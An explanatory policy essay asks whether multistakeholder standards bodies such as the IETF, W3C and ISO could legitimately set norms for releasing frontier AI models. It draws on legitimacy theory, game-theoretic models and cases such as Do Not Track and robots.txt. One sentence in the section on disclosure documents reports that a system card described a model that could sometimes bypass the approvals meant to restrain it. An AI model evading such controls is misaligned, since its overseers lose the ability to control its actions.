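# Can Multistakeholder Standards Processes Legitimately Set Norms for Releasing Powerful AI Models?

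## What a release norm is and what standards bodies do

A release norm is a shared rule about when, how and to whom a developer makes an AI model available, and what the developer must test or disclose first. The companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available at the time) settle most of these matters themselves, sometimes under government pressure. Engineers, by contrast, have for decades agreed on internet protocols in standards bodies, which are organisations that write technical or procedural rules that others may choose to adopt. Several of these bodies use a multistakeholder process, in which companies, governments, civil society, academics and individuals all take part and no single group decides alone. The question for AI is whether such a process could write release norms that developers would treat as binding and that other people would have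 reason to trust.

In September 2026, OpenAI faced the kind of decision that a release norm would govern. Its new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During testing, it chained together two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, Fried (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework, a rating it had never given before. OpenAI then planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It conceded that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own systems.

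OpenAI decided whether to release Astra, who would get which version, and what testing was enough, using thresholds it had written itself. Governments sometimes influence these decisions too. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted another model at the Trump administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

### Ways to release a model

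Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Four options matter most for powerful models.

A developer can keep a model for internal use only, but it still has to decide how its own staff may use it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a new model's public release by six weeks and limited how its employees could use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough, and that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with progress by January.

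A developer can also give access to selected users. Google did this in September 2026, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Under a paid interface, anyone with an account can use the model, but it stays on machines run by the developer or its cloud partners. The developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this "structured access" and traces the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane. A developer can also offer the same model at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the company sold Fable to the general public but offered Mythos only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

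Finally, a developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

Only this last step is irreversible. A developer that finds a problem in a model behind an interface can tighten the filters, narrow the list of users or switch the model off. Once the weights are out, anyone who holds them can copy them, run the model without filters, and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can take down its download page, and a licence may give it grounds to sue over misuse, but neither recovers the copies already made. Some developers require users to apply before downloading. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) therefore distinguishes gated from ungated downloads, though a gate only controls who receives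 the weights first, and any recipient can pass them on.

Developers have incomplete control over a model offered through an interface. Switching it off does not undo what people have already done with it, and others can copy some of its abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk, often through thousands of fake accounts, and trains another model on them. Anthropic considers this a safety risk because the copied abilities can then spread without adequate safeguards, and it has changed its interface to make distillation harder. Still, a rule for interface access can rely on some correction after release, whereas a rule for published weights has to take effect beforehand. One person interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore proposed releasing models in stages: research papers and the general design first, then an interface,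 and finally the weights.

### What a release norm could fix

A norm could cover any of the following, alone or together.

- Capability thresholds, meaning the level of a dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is one, and Anthropic has risk tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company draws its own lines, so a model that triggers one company's safeguards might not trigger another's.
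- Required tests, including who runs them and with how much access. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts try to draw dangerous help on chemical and biological weapons out of it, ran automated evaluations, and held a tabletop exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It also commissioned two outside organisations to attack Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. By November it had placed outside evaluators, among them METR and SecureBio, inside the company with what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access".
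- Notice and waiting periods. A rule could require a developer to warn a government, or the maintainers of vulnerable software, some weeks ahead. When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra it was still reporting the two flaws to the maintainers. Waiting periods can apply inside a company too: Anthropic plans to try a two-week pause before it uses a frontier model to train later ones.
- Access tiers: who may use the version with fewer safeguards, and who checks them. Anthropic vets its own applicants, although it has worked with the US government on access for biologists. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* contains a proposal to hand this job to regulators.
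- Disclosure documents. Developers commonly publish a "system card", which describes a model's tests and known faults. In the one for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discussed how the model could still sometimes bypass the approvals meant to restrain it. A norm could say what every such document must contain.
- The meaning of "open". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, because developers who publish weights often hold back the training code and data. People do not agree even on the form a definition should take. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes approaches that treat openness as a gradient, as a score, or as a plain yes or no.

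Another choice is how much legitimate work a safeguard may block. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards stopped 60% fewer harmless requests than the old ones, in part because it had decided to let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. That decision changed which work was permitted, not how accurately the safeguards detected forbidden work. A norm on safeguards would have to address both permitted uses and detection accuracy.

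### Standards, laws, policies and pledges

A rule on any of these points could come in several legal forms, and people often use the word "standard" for all of them.

A law applies to everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or agency can punish a breach. A company policy binds only the firm that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. A voluntary pledge is a public promise, usually in general terms, and whoever breaks it risks little beyond their reputation. In the 2024 Seoul Declaration, for example, ten countries and the European Union committed to promoting international standards for AI, without saying what the standards should contain.

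A standard, as used here, is a text that a standards body adopts through a published procedure and that any number of parties can follow. It should be specific enough for an outsider to check whether someone has followed it. Most standards are voluntary. They can become binding when lawmakers refer to them in legislation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out, and buyers can also write them into contracts.

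Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 shows how these forms overlap in a single release. The company measured the model against its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It added a hidden watermark to the model's text because it and 190 others had signed a European code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. It built a tool for detecting the watermark because the EU's AI Act required one. The code is a hybrid, since signing is voluntary but its purpose is to help companies comply with the Act.

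### The bodies that write standards

The bodies differ in who may join, and that affects nearly everything else about them.

| Body | Who joins | How it decides | What its output binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), for internet protocols | Individuals, whoever employs them | Rough consensus: participants must consider and answer every objection, though not everyone need be satisfied. A steering group gives final approval | Nobody formally; adoption is voluntary |
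| W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), for web technology | Member organisations that pay dues, plus invited experts | Consensus in working groups, then review by the members | Nobody formally; browser makers and website builders choose |
| ISO and IEC, for international standards of every kind | National standards bodies | Committees seek consensus, then national bodies vote as equals | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to the standard |
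| CEN-CENELEC, for European standards | National standards bodies and committees of European countries | Committees seek consensus, then national members cast weighted votes | National members, which must adopt it as their own national standard; firms may still choose |
| ICANN, for the domain name system | Companies, governments, technical experts and user groups, through separate councils and committees | Councils draft policy and a board adopts it | The companies that run and sell domain names, through their contracts |
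| Industry consortia | Companies, usually for a fee | Each consortium sets its own rules | Members, as far as they agree |

The IETF has the most unusual membership, because everyone takes part as an individual and an employer's name earns no special treatment, as its chair, Roman Danyliw, explained at a UN internet forum in June 2025. It has about 125 working groups in six technical areas, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). The groups write protocols, which Danyliw described as building blocks that others use to make services, and the IETF judges its success by whether people choose to adopt them. However, *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (Nottingham, 2023) observes that once nearly everyone follows an internet standard, it constrains the people who never agreed to it, because they need to communicate with everyone else.

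ISO and IEC do the most established work on AI standards, through a joint subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. It has published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, ISO and IEC respond to proposals their members have approved rather than setting their own agenda, typically revise a standard every five years, and sell most of their texts. The engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also write AI standards. IEEE's participants come disproportionately from the United States, and the ITU works in a more political setting.

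Researchers also classify standards by whether they set terminology, management processes, measurements, product tests, or interfaces between systems, such as internet protocols. A release norm would draw on every category except interfaces: terminology to define "open", measurements and tests for capability thresholds, and processes for notice and access. In 2024, AI standards work still focused on terminology but had begun to move towards management processes. By then, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had suggested "standardized protocols for frontier AI model deployment" as a topic for standards, which comes close to a release norm.

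### How a draft becomes an internet standard

An IETF standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a public working document with no official status. In *The Internet Standards Process*, Salz and Bradner (2026) explain that a working group usually develops the draft and recommends it to the steering group, which then issues a "last call" for comments across the whole IETF. Anyone may comment, and the period lasts at least two weeks. The steering group then approves the document or sends it back, and people who disagree with the decision can appeal. An approved text becomes a Proposed Standard and joins the numbered series known as RFCs. It can later become an Internet Standard if it has at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely used. Salz and Bradner's slides for the July 2026 IETF meeting, *2026bis update* (2026), show that they were still revising their description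 of the process. Until the IETF approves their text, the 1996 rules and their amendments apply.

TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts much of the traffic between web browsers and websites, took more than four years to go through this process. The public log attached to IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) dates the first draft to 17 April 2014. The working group opened its last call in November 2016 and held the draft back for two months so that cryptographers could examine it. Participants argued most about a faster way of connecting whose first data an attacker could capture and send again. The group kept it, with a warning and a condition on its use. The group passed the draft to the steering group in April 2017, took it back in July, and then paused because connections failed more often in trials on the live internet. After further testing and new drafts,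 the IETF-wide last call closed on 2 March 2018. One member of the steering group briefly blocked approval, objecting that the text placed new duties on users of the older version who would probably never read it. The steering group approved draft 28 on 21 March. By then, more than ten implementations from different sources worked together. The standard was published on 10 August 2018, as TechTarget's *Finalized TLS 1.3 update has been published at last* (2018) reported. Seven years later, the steering group approved a revised text, IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2025).

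A proposal can also reach the steering group without a working group, but the last call must then run for at least four weeks. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Illyes, Zeller and colleagues, 2022) took this route. It covers robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. The draft described rules that crawlers "are expected to obey". Danyliw, then on the steering group, suggested "are requested to honor" instead, because nothing could make a crawler obey the file or even look for it.

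## What makes a standard legitimate

Robots.txt works only as far as the companies that run crawlers choose to honour it. Scholars use the word "legitimacy" both for whether those companies accept the rule and for whether they ought to. A rule-making body has sociological legitimacy when the people subject to its rules accept its authority, and normative legitimacy when it has a right to that authority, whatever people think. D'Agostino (2005), in *Legitimacy in a Pluralist Context*, notes that sociological legitimacy comes in degrees, because an arrangement may have the support of more or fewer of the people concerned.

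Whether people accept a standard is a separate question from whether the body that set it had the right to do so. AI developers might all follow a release norm they had written to suit themselves and ignore a fairer one. People also accept authority for reasons that have little to do with its merits. *Lowering your standards* (Mason 2019), a doctoral study of the W3C, draws on the sociologist Mark Suchman's distinction between acceptance out of self-interest, out of moral approval, and because an institution seems necessary or inevitable. Only moral approval involves a judgement that the body deserves its authority. Wide adoption of a standard is therefore weak evidence that the body behind it had the right to make rules for others.

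Mason argues that a firm's willingness to follow a consortium's specification often depends on how open and fair the firm thinks the process was, as well as on the quality of the text. An AI standards body without legal powers would therefore have to attend to both.

### Who decided, how they decided, and whether the rule works

Much of the writing on normative legitimacy starts from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who distinguished government by the people from government for the people. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it affects have a say in it, and output legitimacy when it solves a problem they share. Later scholars, including Vivien Schmidt, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how the decision-makers conduct the process. The chapter *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* adopts Schmidt's version as the most relevant to standards in information and communication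 technology.

Standards bodies have difficulty claiming input legitimacy. A state can identify its citizens and let them vote, but nobody can draw up an electoral roll for the internet. ISO and the European bodies address this by giving seats to countries. *Standardization and the Democratic Design of Information and Communication Technology* (Iversen, Vedel and Werle, 2004) points out that national seats can still leave out many of the interests within each country. Taking part requires time and money for travel and fees, and only about 0.1% of the experts on German standards committees represented employees. The IETF avoids the problem of national seats by having individual members, but they still need the time and money to take part.

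Throughput legitimacy concerns how a process works once people are taking part. It depends on whether participants can see the relevant documents, and whether they give reasons for their positions, treat opponents with respect and answer objections.

Internet engineers have traditionally relied on output for legitimacy. ISO once developed a set of networking protocols, OSI, that rivaled TCP/IP, the set that the IETF maintains. OSI had more international support at first, and ISO's procedure was more formal and representative. But ISO's participants repeatedly failed to agree on the details while IETF engineers built and tested working versions, and by the early 1990s TCP/IP had overtaken OSI. Mason uses the episode to warn that more rigorous procedure can make a body less effective.

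Output legitimacy needs an agreed measure of success, though. Engineers can check whether two programs exchange data correctly, but they have no equivalent check for whether a standard protects privacy enough, because a civil liberties group and an advertising company will weigh privacy differently. Much of what a release norm would settle depends on similar value judgments. For example, judging whether OpenAI's limits on Astra were a good result requires first deciding how much legitimate repair work is worth giving up to hinder attackers, so it matters a great deal who decides and how.

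The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a broader test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), and thought it unrealistic to demand that such bodies be democracies in their own right. They asked for the following instead:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
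- The institution does not persist in serious injustice.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do clearly better.
- Its conduct broadly matches its own stated procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to check all this, and to contest its goals as well as its performance.

The condition about states fits private standards bodies badly, since no government has to consent to the IETF, but the other conditions apply well. The comparison with feasible alternatives matters most for AI, because the main alternative to a shared release norm is currently each company's own policy. A standards body could fall well short of democratic ideals and still be better than that. But it would fail the condition about conduct if it advertised an open process while a few firms settled the text in private, even if the text were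 good.

### Froomkin's case for the IETF

The law professor Michael Froomkin made the most ambitious claim for an existing standards body in *Habermas@discourse.net* (2003), which tested the IETF against the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, a norm gains authority when everyone it affects could discuss it as free and equal participants, without coercion, so that only the better argument decides the outcome. Participants must consider the matter from everyone else's position and be willing to change their minds. Philosophers usually treat this as an ideal that real institutions can only approach.

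Froomkin argued that the IETF is one of the few real institutions to meet "Habermas's notoriously demanding procedural conditions". He pointed to its open, transparent working groups and to how consciously participants reflect on their own procedures. In an email that Farber (2009) circulated, Froomkin called the resulting rule system "both self-reflexive and legitimate". Self-reflexive here means that participants also debate and rewrite the rules by which they make rules, as they were still doing in 2026.

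One criticism of this is that few users take part, even though anyone can. Iversen and colleagues cite the researcher Kai Jakobs, who found users as scarce on IETF mailing lists and at its meetings as on the committees of the official bodies. Their absence mattered less at the start, when the engineers who built the internet were also the people using it. An open meeting of engineers was then close to a meeting of everyone affected, which is no longer true. Other critics, whom Mason surveys, say that participants increasingly argue for their employers' commercial interests, which is the kind of strategic behaviour that Habermas wanted people to set aside.

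The most damaging objection is that consensus may not suit every subject. Liu (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in Internet Coordination*, argued that consensus came easily to the IETF because its participants formed a fairly small community with shared professional values, and because they could measure whether a proposal worked. If either condition is missing, the method may fail. Liu's example was the domain name system, where the company in charge of ".com" handed out names first come, first served, and trademark owners sued people who had registered their trademarks as domain names. Reformers proposed new kinds of domain name, much as they would have proposed a new protocol. But testing software cannot settle who should get a valuable name, because that is a question about distribution. Liu concluded that some minimal government role might be necessary. He also suspected that the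 standards process had drawn legitimacy from government all along, since US agencies had paid for much of the early internet and stayed in the background as a check.

Mason applied the theory to the W3C, whose style of decision-making resembles the IETF's. He analysed mailing-list messages about Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard for playing copy-protected video in web browsers, and coded them for qualities such as respect, inclusion and whether people justified their views. He concluded that the W3C lacked procedural legitimacy in this case because it treated itself as a purely technical coordinator, which left no proper place for objections of principle. The study concerns a different body, so it does not refute Froomkin on the IETF, but it does show that an open, consensus-seeking process can handle a policy dispute badly while its leaders believe their work is purely technical.

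Some scholars would therefore divide the work between a policy process and a technical one. Jeremy Malcolm, a critic of the W3C whom Mason quotes, wanted a separate, more structured multistakeholder process to settle the policy before engineers wrote the standard. Gehring and Kerler (2008) similarly found that standards for the European single market gain legitimacy only when political and technical deliberation come together.

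Release norms would have to address both technical questions and questions about who should have access. Specialists can test whether a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and Froomkin's picture of reasoned agreement among experts suits that question reasonably well. The question of who should have such a model, and what burden everyone else should bear as a result, looks more like the dispute over domain names.

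### Does a voluntary standard need legitimacy at all?

There is a shorter way with all of this. Most standards are voluntary, and one might think that a rule nobody has to follow needs no special justification. Werle and Iversen (2006), in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, disagreed: they argued that voluntary standards, as well as mandatory ones, need some kind of democratic legitimacy. The reasoning appears in more detail in the 2004 article by Iversen and colleagues, and it goes roughly like this:

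1. Choices about a network technology affect people who did not make them. Each decision to use or avoid a technology changes its value to everyone else, and its design can help or hinder values such as privacy.
2. Standards committees increasingly make these choices early, before there are products on the market, in order to fix the path that the technology will take.
3. Once people have installed a technology, changing it becomes extremely difficult, and those who would have preferred another standard come under "soft implementation pressure" to conform.
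4. So people who took no part in the early choices lose options.
5. Whoever narrows other people's options in this way owes them a justification.

Iversen and colleagues concede that input legitimacy is of minor importance while standards remain voluntary. They look mainly to output legitimacy, which requires that standards serve the interests of the people who have to live with them. Werle and Iversen observed standards bodies moving toward output legitimacy by taking non-commercial values into account without including every advocate of those values. That saves time, but it leaves participants to judge what the absent advocates would want.

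The reply is that nobody owes a justification. Its best-known defenders, Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake, were writing about international institutions in general. Nagel regarded such institutions as voluntary associations or contracts among independent parties, which do not claim a right to impose decisions by force. Blake added that an institution that does not coerce individuals directly need not meet the demands people make of a state. On this view, the IETF offers protocols that others choose to accept. A company that dislikes an IETF protocol can write its own and try to persuade the market.

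Everyone may have to use a standard in practice even if no law requires it. When Liu wrote, no statute, regulation or contract required computers on the internet to follow the IETF's protocols or to rely on the one central directory of top-level domains such as ".com" and ".uk". In theory they could all have switched to another directory. Eugene Kashpureff set up a rival, but it had limited success because a directory is of little use until millions of other computers rely on it too. Liu wrote that anyone who rejects a widely adopted standard "will effectively be severed from the Internet".

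A defender of the reply can rightly say that the IETF coerces nobody and that the pressure to adopt its standards comes from millions of free choices. This is a good reason not to demand elections to the IETF. But people make those choices to match one another, and a committee decided which standard they would match on. The freedom to refuse a standard does not protect people who would have to give up the internet to exercise it.

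The reply that adoption is voluntary is weaker for standards that restrict people who never chose to adopt them. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) gives websites a common way to use digital rights management, the software that controls how people can play and copy a video. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) approved it in 2017 after more than five years of work. Supporters wanted to protect video from copyright infringement and help streaming services grow, while opponents saw a threat to accessibility, security and users' rights. Browser makers and streaming companies could decide whether to adopt the standard, but viewers, whose use of the video the software restricts, could not. Their position is common. According to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019), most of the standards that shape what people can buy, use and do online come from a process that affects everyone but is controlled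 by a self-appointed few.

Supporters of EME could answer that film studios would have restricted copying with or without the W3C, so the standard took little away from viewers. They may be right, but they would be defending the standard by its effects on people outside the process, and so accepting that the W3C had to justify it to those people.

The reply is therefore right that voluntary standards need less legitimacy, but wrong that they need none. A rule needs more legitimacy when refusing it has worse consequences, and when it affects more people who had no chance to refuse. A release norm could be wholly voluntary for developers and still affect many people who can't opt out because they don't release models. If it let developers publish the weights of a model that helps people break into computers, the owners of those computers would bear the consequences. If it restricted such a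 model to vetted organisations, a small hospital's security staff might not get access.

### The official tests

Governments face the same problem when they decide which private standards to rely on, and they have answered it mostly with rules about procedure. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should generally base product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement set out six principles for the bodies that write these standards. The bodies should be transparent, open to all WTO members, and impartial, and they should seek consensus. Their standards should be effective and relevant to real needs. They should also avoid duplicating or contradicting other bodies' work and help developing countries take part. Werle (2001) argued that the WTO's view of standards organisations does not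 match the existing ones well.

In the United States, Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The process that produces these standards must have openness, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus, which the circular defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Openness means that interested parties have "meaningful opportunities to participate" without discrimination, and that the procedures are transparent. A 2012 EU regulation similarly requires decision-making to be open to all interested parties in the markets that a standard affects.

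Most of these criteria concern input and throughput, and only the WTO's principle of effectiveness and relevance deals directly with output. The EU's wording also covers only parties in the affected markets, which would include AI developers and their customers but may not include someone harmed by a model they never bought.

In an article for APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, Mark Nottingham argues that people expect too much of openness. Nottingham chairs the IETF's working group on HTTP, the protocol for loading web pages. An open process doesn't make everyone able to take part, he argues, since the work demands expertise, a great deal of time and frequent travel. Those who do take part may have no influence, because a handful of specialists often act as gatekeepers for each topic and rarely accept outsiders' ideas. Participants are also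 unelected, so they don't represent anyone in a democratic sense. Nottingham concludes that openness adds almost nothing to input legitimacy, and that standards bodies earn most of their legitimacy from the checks in their procedures and the success of their standards. He still regards openness as necessary, partly because it helps to prevent anti-competitive behaviour.

He is just as sceptical of the word "multistakeholder", which he thinks means little more than "not run by governments". The term does not specify which groups may take part or what rights they have, so an AI body that called itself multistakeholder would still have to settle both.

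### Five questions to ask of a standards body

Judging input, throughput and output legitimacy means asking whether those affected could take part, whether the participants answered objections, and whether the rule works. If a body is excused from stricter tests because its standards are voluntary, someone also has to check that people really are free to refuse them, and that those who aren't can at least appeal. One way to refuse a standard is to take its text elsewhere. Nottingham notes that a permissive licence on some W3C documents allowed HTML, the language of web pages, to move to a rival group, whereas most standards bodies keep control of their texts.

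The last question is how to hold a standards committee accountable, since voters cannot remove it as they can a government. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, studied systems in which several regulators share authority, and urged reformers to look at how those regulators actually respond to demands for accountability before proposing more remedies. A formal right to complain does little if the body never changes anything in response.

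| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Could those affected take part? | Attendance and authorship records, who paid for people's time, and whether outsiders' proposals ever reached the final text |
| Were objections answered? | Public archives showing each serious objection, the reply to it, and any change that followed |
| Does the rule work? | Results in use, judged by a measure of success that people outside the drafting group also accept |
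| Can a party refuse or appeal? | What refusal costs in practice, for people who never joined as well as for members, and how past appeals ended |
| Who holds the body to account? | Cases in which a court, government, funder or rival body forced it to change a decision |

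## Why firms follow some standards and ignore others

A standards body can consult widely, answer every objection and still publish a standard that nobody uses. Nottingham (2024) estimates in *There Are No Standards Police* that for every success such as HTTP, hundreds of documents from the IETF, the W3C and other bodies never caught on. The title is what IETF regulars tell newcomers who expect somebody to punish firms that ignore its texts, as some do. Firms that run websites still follow the successful standards closely, because they would be worse off if they did not. Not every rule a standards body might write comes with that incentive.

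### Why a protocol needs no police

A technology has network effects when each user gains more from it as more people use it. If one person leaves a telephone network of eleven people, the other ten lose one contact each, while the person who left loses all ten. Nickerson and zur Muehlen write of internet standards in *The Ecology of Standards Processes* that "There is no coercion", and that the incentive to follow them comes from network effects and economies of scale.

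Suppose two firms must each choose between two protocols, A and B. Each earns 10 if they choose the same one, because their products then work together, and 2 if they don't. A firm that expects its rival to use A will therefore use A, and the same holds for B. Once both firms use the same protocol, neither can do better by changing alone. Economists call this an equilibrium. A standard only has to lead each firm to expect the other to follow it. This is a coordination standard, a rule that each party wants to follow if others do.

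Firms can still disagree about which protocol to pick. Suppose the second firm has already built its products around B and would earn only 7 if both firms used A. It will argue for B in the committee, but if everyone else adopts A, it will follow them, because it would earn only 2 by staying with B. Firms therefore have reason to argue while the standard is being drafted, but little reason to deviate once it is adopted.

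Coordination sometimes fails. Nickerson and zur Muehlen followed 505 people through nine institutions as they tried for 12 years, without success, to agree on standards for linking companies' business processes across the web. Part of the reason is that a shared standard enlarges the market but also lets competitors in, so a dominant firm with a huge network of its own may earn more by going alone. Nickerson and zur Muehlen thought incentives explained only part of the failure, and also blamed the standards bodies' bylaws and inherited values.

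### When each firm gains by breaking the rule

Suppose two developers have each finished a powerful model, and a release norm calls for both to wait three months while outsiders test the models. The table shows what each firm earns.

| | Firm B delays | Firm B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delays | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
| Firm A ships early | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

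If firm B delays, firm A earns 8 by delaying and 10 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 4 by delaying and 5 by shipping. A therefore earns more by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and earn 5, though each would have earned 8 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Publishing a standard does not solve it, because each firm can know the rule, agree with it and trust the other to keep it, and still gain 2 by breaking it. A rule like this, which a party would gain by breaking, is a restraint standard.

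If shipping early carries a penalty of *s*, a firm that ships while its rival waits earns 10 − *s*. It will prefer to wait only if that is less than 8, so the penalty must be more than 2. With a smaller penalty, one firm can end up waiting while the other ships and takes the market. For example, if the penalty is 1.5, a firm would rather wait if its rival ships (4 against 3.5), but would rather ship if its rival waits (8.5 against 8). The figure of 2 assumes that every breach costs the firm the full penalty. If enforcers catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

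Firms that compete repeatedly can punish each other for breaking a standard. If A breaks it once and B responds by never delaying a release again, A gains 2 now but earns 5 instead of 8 at every later release. That deters A as long as it gives each release at least 40% of the weight it gives the one before. So a restraint standard could survive without an outside enforcer if the firms are few, can see each other's breaches and expect to keep competing. A firm that thinks the next model will decide the contest will care little about later releases.

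The game is also too simple, because firms can face penalties without a shared rule. Anthropic imposed its six-week delay in November 2026 although none required it. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity can work as a penalty, and so can a firm's own convictions. For some firms these may already add up to more than 2, but a norm has to hold for the firms that feel these pressures least.

Then a third developer, which never agreed to the delay, publishes a comparable model during the three months. Some customers go to it, and the value of joint delay falls from 8 to 6 for each of the two firms that waited. If the other numbers stay the same, a firm that breaks the agreement now gains 10 − 6 = 4, and only a penalty above 4 will deter it. The threat of retaliation weakens even more. The firm gains 4 now and loses only 1 at each later release, so retaliation deters it only if it gives each release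 at least 80% of the weight of the one before.

This result depends on the newcomer hurting firms that wait more than a firm that ships. That seems likely, since a firm with a product on sale can compete with the newcomer for customers. If the newcomer took 2 from a firm whether it waited or shipped, the necessary penalty would stay at 2. If joint delay became worth less than 5, the two firms would earn more by both shipping. Only benefits to people not counted in the table, such as the owners of computers that the model could attack, would then justify the delay.

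Competition law also makes it hard for standards bodies to enforce restraint. According to Nottingham, governments let competitors cooperate in these bodies on the understanding that nobody, or at least nobody setting the standard, will force firms to adopt the result. Coordination standards work without such force, but restraint standards need a penalty, and a standards body that imposed one would risk losing its legal protection.

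Most candidates for a release norm mix coordination and restraint, but lean toward one. Shared test formats and common templates for system cards are largely coordination. If two developers run the same test for dangerous biological knowledge under the same conditions, customers and regulators can compare the results, and neither developer has to run a separate version for each audience. A developer may still be tempted to test half-heartedly or leave out an embarrassing result, so a template could spread by itself even if honest reporting did not. Capability thresholds involve both, since agreeing how to measure an ability is coordination and accepting extra duties once a model has it is restraint. Delays and limits on access are almost entirely restraint, because the developer turns away paying customers whom a rival can serve.

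Internet standards bodies have mostly written coordination standards, but at least three times they have tried to write texts that asked firms to give something up.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites, and the advertising companies embedded in them, not to track the user. When it was on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request. Researchers proposed the idea in 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, backed it the next year. In 2011 the W3C set up a working group to decide what companies that received the signal should do.

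Sending the Do Not Track signal cost browser makers almost nothing. Honouring it would have cost advertising companies money, and a company that ignored it could sell better-targeted adverts than a rival that complied. Advertisers and privacy advocates also disagreed about what "tracking" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop tailoring adverts to people's browsing, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences and detecting fraud. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to end. Microsoft made agreement harder in 2012 by turning the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, which let advertisers argue that it no longer expressed anyone's choice.

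The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, left the W3C's Do Not Track working group in 2013. Yahoo, which had honoured the signal, stopped the following year, and in January 2019 the W3C closed the group because too few companies had adopted its work. *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* (Nottingham, 2024) gives two reasons for the failure: the participants could not agree on the meaning of the term, and adoption was voluntary. Either would probably have been enough. Even with an agreed definition, the advertising companies would have had the same reason to ignore the signal.

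Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser again adds one line to each request, but this time there was a law behind it. California had given its residents the right to tell businesses not to sell their personal data, and its regulations required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request. In August 2022 the state's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, whose alleged breaches included ignoring the signal. Colorado and Connecticut also require businesses to honour such signals, and a California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer one from January 2027.

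Not all firms comply, and the attorney general has pursued some that did not. But the law supplied the penalty that Do Not Track lacked, and it defined which sales of data a person could refuse, which settled the argument that had broken up the W3C group. Global Privacy Control is therefore weak evidence that a standards process can restrain firms, because legislators did the difficult part and engineers then made the right easy to use.

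### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Robots.txt lasted for decades without such a law because, for most of that time, it was close to a coordination standard. Search engines wanted pages and website owners wanted visitors. The file let owners steer crawlers away from pages that nobody needed to find, which saved effort on both sides. A search engine that ignored the file could expect owners to block it.

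AI training upset that bargain, since a developer can train a model on an article without sending its publisher any readers. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) notes that most publishers had not foreseen this use of their work. Many turned to robots.txt because they had nothing better. It is poorly suited to the job because a site owner has to name each company's crawler separately, and new ones keep appearing. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported that Google was still pointing out in October 2026 that the file governs crawling, not what a company later does with the content.

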